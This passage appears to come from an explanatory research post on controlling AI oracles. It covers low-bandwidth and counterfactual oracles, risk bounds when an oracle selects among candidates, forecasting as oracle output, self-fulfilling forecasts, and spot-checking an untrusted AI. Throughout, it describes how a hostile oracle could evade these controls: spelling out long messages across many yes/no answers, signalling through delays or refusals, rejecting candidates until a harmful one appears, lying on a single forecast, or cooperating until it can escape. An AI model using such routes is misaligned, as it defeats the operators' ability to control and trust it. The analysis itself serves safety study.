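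The episodic condition is also hard to guarantee. In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one commenter warns that getting an oracle to care only about the question it is given "may be a hard problem". Developers control the reward in training, but systems with different goals can behave the same way there. A system whose only goal is its next reward would answer well. A system whose goal is to get free would also answer well, in order to stay in use, until it had an opportunity worth taking.

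Ord suggested resetting the oracle after every answer. This erases its memory but leaves its goals unchanged, so copies that reason identically might each work out the same long message and give the part that fits the question they receive.

### Long messages from short answers

An obvious objection to low-bandwidth oracles is that limiting the information in each answer does not limit the total across many answers. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, five yes/no answers identify one character, so 10,000 answers spell out a page of 2,000 characters. An impatient operator could get a treatment plan from a yes/no oracle this way, and the plan could be as manipulative as one the oracle wrote directly.

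Armstrong and O'Rourke's conditions rule out asking an oracle for a treatment plan one bit at a time. Nobody can tell whether the 300th bit is right before the plan is complete, so the operators could not settle the reward for that bit before asking for the next. Where people can check every bit separately, an oracle that maximizes only its next reward does best by giving the right bit each time and gains nothing by planning a message. The conditions therefore protect safety by excluding most long texts. They also depend on the operators to follow them, since nothing in the machine prevents the operators from asking 10,000 questions in a row.

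Ordinary use would break the rule too. One full request to OpenAI's service for short answers returns 400 yes/no answers before anyone has checked the first. If developers train another model on an oracle's verdicts, the bits also accumulate in that model's weights. The experiment with 13 trainable numbers suggests that a few hundred well-chosen bits can change a model's behaviour considerably.

The operators also have to count everything the oracle can vary. If it may decline to answer, a yes/no question has three possible replies. If it can choose how long to take, the delay also carries information, unless a program releases every answer at a fixed time.

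### A limit on the harm from selection

When an oracle only chooses among candidates that a trusted generator wrote, its power to do harm has a simple limit. Suppose each candidate is harmful with probability e. In the worst case, the oracle returns a harmful candidate whenever the list contains one. If the candidates are independent, a list of N contains no harmful candidate with probability (1 − e)^N, so

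chance of a harmful result ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^N ≤ N × e

If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, the limits are:

| Candidates | Bits in the choice | Highest chance of a harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.08% |
| 128 | 7 | 1.3% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.7% |
| 16,384 | 14 | 81% |

Each extra bit doubles the list of options and so roughly doubles the risk, until it nears certainty. In general, a choice of b bits can make a harmful result at most 2^b times as likely as a random pick would.

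The benefit of a longer list depends on how often the generator is right. If a share p of candidates is correct, a list needs about 2.3/p candidates to have a 90% chance of containing a correct one. If a share e is harmful, the risk from a hostile oracle is then about 2.3 × e/p, as long as that number is small. When one candidate in ten is correct, 22 candidates are enough and the risk is 0.2%, but when only one in a thousand is correct, the list needs about 2,300 and the risk is 21%. The risk therefore depends on the ratio of harmful to correct candidates, which is likely to be highest on hard problems, where people would most want a powerful oracle's help.

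The calculation assumes above all that somebody knows e, the fraction of candidates that are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that e is below one in 10,000, people would have to examine about 30,000 candidates and find no harmful ones. They would also have to recognise harm, which is difficult when it is a subtle security hole in a long program. A weak generator is less likely to write a clever attack, but it also solves fewer hard problems.

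Reviewing the oracle's choice before using it helps, but the oracle could still pick a harmful candidate that the reviewers would miss, so e in the formula should count only harmful candidates that would pass review. If reviewers miss one in ten harmful candidates, the limit for 128 candidates falls from 1.3% to 0.13%.

The generator must also be independent of the oracle. If both come from the same model, the generator might write harmful candidates more often when it predicts that a cooperative oracle will choose among them. Training the generator on the oracle's earlier choices may also make harmful candidates more common than they were when e was measured. The candidates do not have to be independent of each other, since the simpler limit N × e holds either way.

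Operators also have to fix the total number of candidates in advance. Suppose an oracle can only accept or reject, which gives one bit at a time, and the generator writes a new candidate after each rejection. A hostile oracle could keep rejecting until a harmful candidate appeared, which would take 10,000 candidates on average. Candidates add up across separate questions too. With 128 candidates for each of 100 questions, the oracle has 12,800 to choose from and a 72% chance of returning at least one harmful candidate.

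The limit does not cover two kinds of failure. Candidates that are harmless alone might be harmful together, such as two changes to a program that jointly open a security hole. An oracle could also choose useless candidates on purpose. A proof checker or a good set of tests would expose that, but someone choosing between research plans might not discover it for years.

### Forecasts as oracle answers

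Forecasting is the closest current example of a short answer that is useful even though nobody can check it when it arrives. A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and people act on that number before they can judge it against the outcome.

Developers can reward honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a system that reports its actual estimate. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system estimates that an event has a 70% chance. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 1 would raise this to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25.

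Many natural rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the system would learn to exaggerate.

For an event with probability p and a forecast of f, the expected squared penalty is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the second is the cost of a wrong or dishonest forecast.

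AI forecasts are now about as good as those of human experts. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of forecasting skill, because anyone can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow, as Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The forecasting site Metaculus instead compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. Typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. In that round, a team of ten professionals forecast 99 of the 297 scored questions.

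Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the latest comparison. The ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). The gap had been far larger a year earlier:

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
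| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer round. The choice of bots mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

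These results show that a number can be valuable without an explanation. The AI system here makes the judgment itself instead of choosing among other people's work. The results are weaker evidence about trust, because the tournament rewards accuracy and the bots have no known reason to mislead anyone.

A good record would not protect people from a forecaster with other aims. Suppose such a system forecasts 99 questions and lies on one of them, reporting 10% for an event it believes is 70% likely. By the formula, the lie adds 0.36 to its expected penalty on that question, but less than 0.004 to its average over all 99. If the event happens, the outcome does not expose the lie either, because events honestly forecast at 10% also happen one time in ten.

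Armstrong and O'Rourke's conditions are also hard to meet for long-range forecasts. The operators must settle one answer before they ask the next question, so after asking for a forecast about the next decade, they would have to wait ten years to ask another.

### Answers that change the outcome

A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast of 95% would start a run and raise the chance to 95%. A forecast of 50% that leaves the chance unchanged has an expected penalty of 0.25, while the forecast that starts the run has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards the system for making the world more predictable.

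Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop it from causing the outcome it predicts. If an oracle is asked which of 32 banks will fail first, naming any of them might cause a run on that bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst ones for a low-bandwidth oracle, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. One example is which of ten regions will have the next large earthquake, since naming a region does not affect where the earthquake happens.

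Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, tries to remove the incentive:

1. The system makes a forecast.
2. With a small probability, a machine hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the system for its accuracy.
3. Otherwise the system gets no reward and the operators shut it down before they read the forecast.

The system earns a reward only when its forecast is hidden, and a hidden forecast cannot influence anyone. The system therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the operators hide the forecast, they must not then put the same question to a second system, because the first would predict what would happen if people read the second system's answer.

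Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct even after people read it, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

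People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, for example how far an epidemic would spread without a warning. An investor who wants to know the actual profit needs a different forecast. The operators must also be able to measure the outcome when the forecast is hidden from them. If they ask whether a treatment will work, they have to give someone the treatment even when they never see the forecast.

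### Results that survive some wrong answers

Deliberate errors do less damage when a result depends on many answers and no small group of them can change it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves that people can then check an untrusted AI's work with relatively few spot checks. This method needs only one AI, whereas earlier proposals had two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and required both to be equally capable and one to be truthful.

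The paper uses "oracle" in a different sense, to mean a source that a computation consults, such as a human expert or a database. The untrusted AI is a separate party that claims to have carried out the computation correctly. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when up to a certain share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their definition allows an early wrong answer to change which questions come later.

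Suppose a procedure needs an expert's yes or no on 100,000 questions, and its result stands as long as no more than 1% of the answers are wrong. In the simplest of the paper's methods for robust computations, the check works like this:

1. The AI carries out the procedure and records every question and answer. It sends the person checking it a short code computed from the whole record, so that it cannot alter an entry later without detection.
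2. The AI supplies a short cryptographic proof that the procedure, given the recorded answers, leads to the claimed result.
3. The checker picks 200 entries at random, and the AI reveals them. The checker puts the same questions to the expert and rejects the result if any answer differs.

If at most 1% of the answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance that 200 checks all miss the errors is at most 0.99^200, or 13%, and 1,000 checks would reduce this to 0.004%. The AI can choose which answers to falsify, but only before it knows which ones the checker will examine. The number of checks needed depends on the share of wrong answers that would still leave the result right, so a procedure with 100 million questions would not need more checks.

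This version assumes that the AI cannot break the cryptography. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against an AI with unlimited computing power. These versions need more communication, and they need more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Another method drops the robustness requirement if the source is a low-degree polynomial. People can convert an ordinary database into this form. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing the AI's version with the true one at a single random point almost always exposes a false version.

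Chen and colleagues note, citing a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, one false answer among 100,000 is enough to change it, and 200 random checks would find that answer only 0.2% of the time. One of the paper's motivating examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, seems to be of this type. A few wrong answers would not change a verdict that at least 95% of the passages are correct, unless the true share was close to 95%. Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust through repetition, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

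The same spot check could apply to a low-bandwidth oracle that supplies many yes/no answers, if people can answer any sampled question themselves. It would suit estimating the share of documents in an archive that are relevant to a lawsuit, where falsifying 1% of the answers shifts the estimate by at most one percentage point, but not a single decision to approve a drug.

The proofs also assume that the checker has a complete description of the procedure and lacks only the time or computing power to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check work on tasks that people do not know how to do. They have not tested their methods in practice, and they do not yet know which realistic tasks are robust enough.
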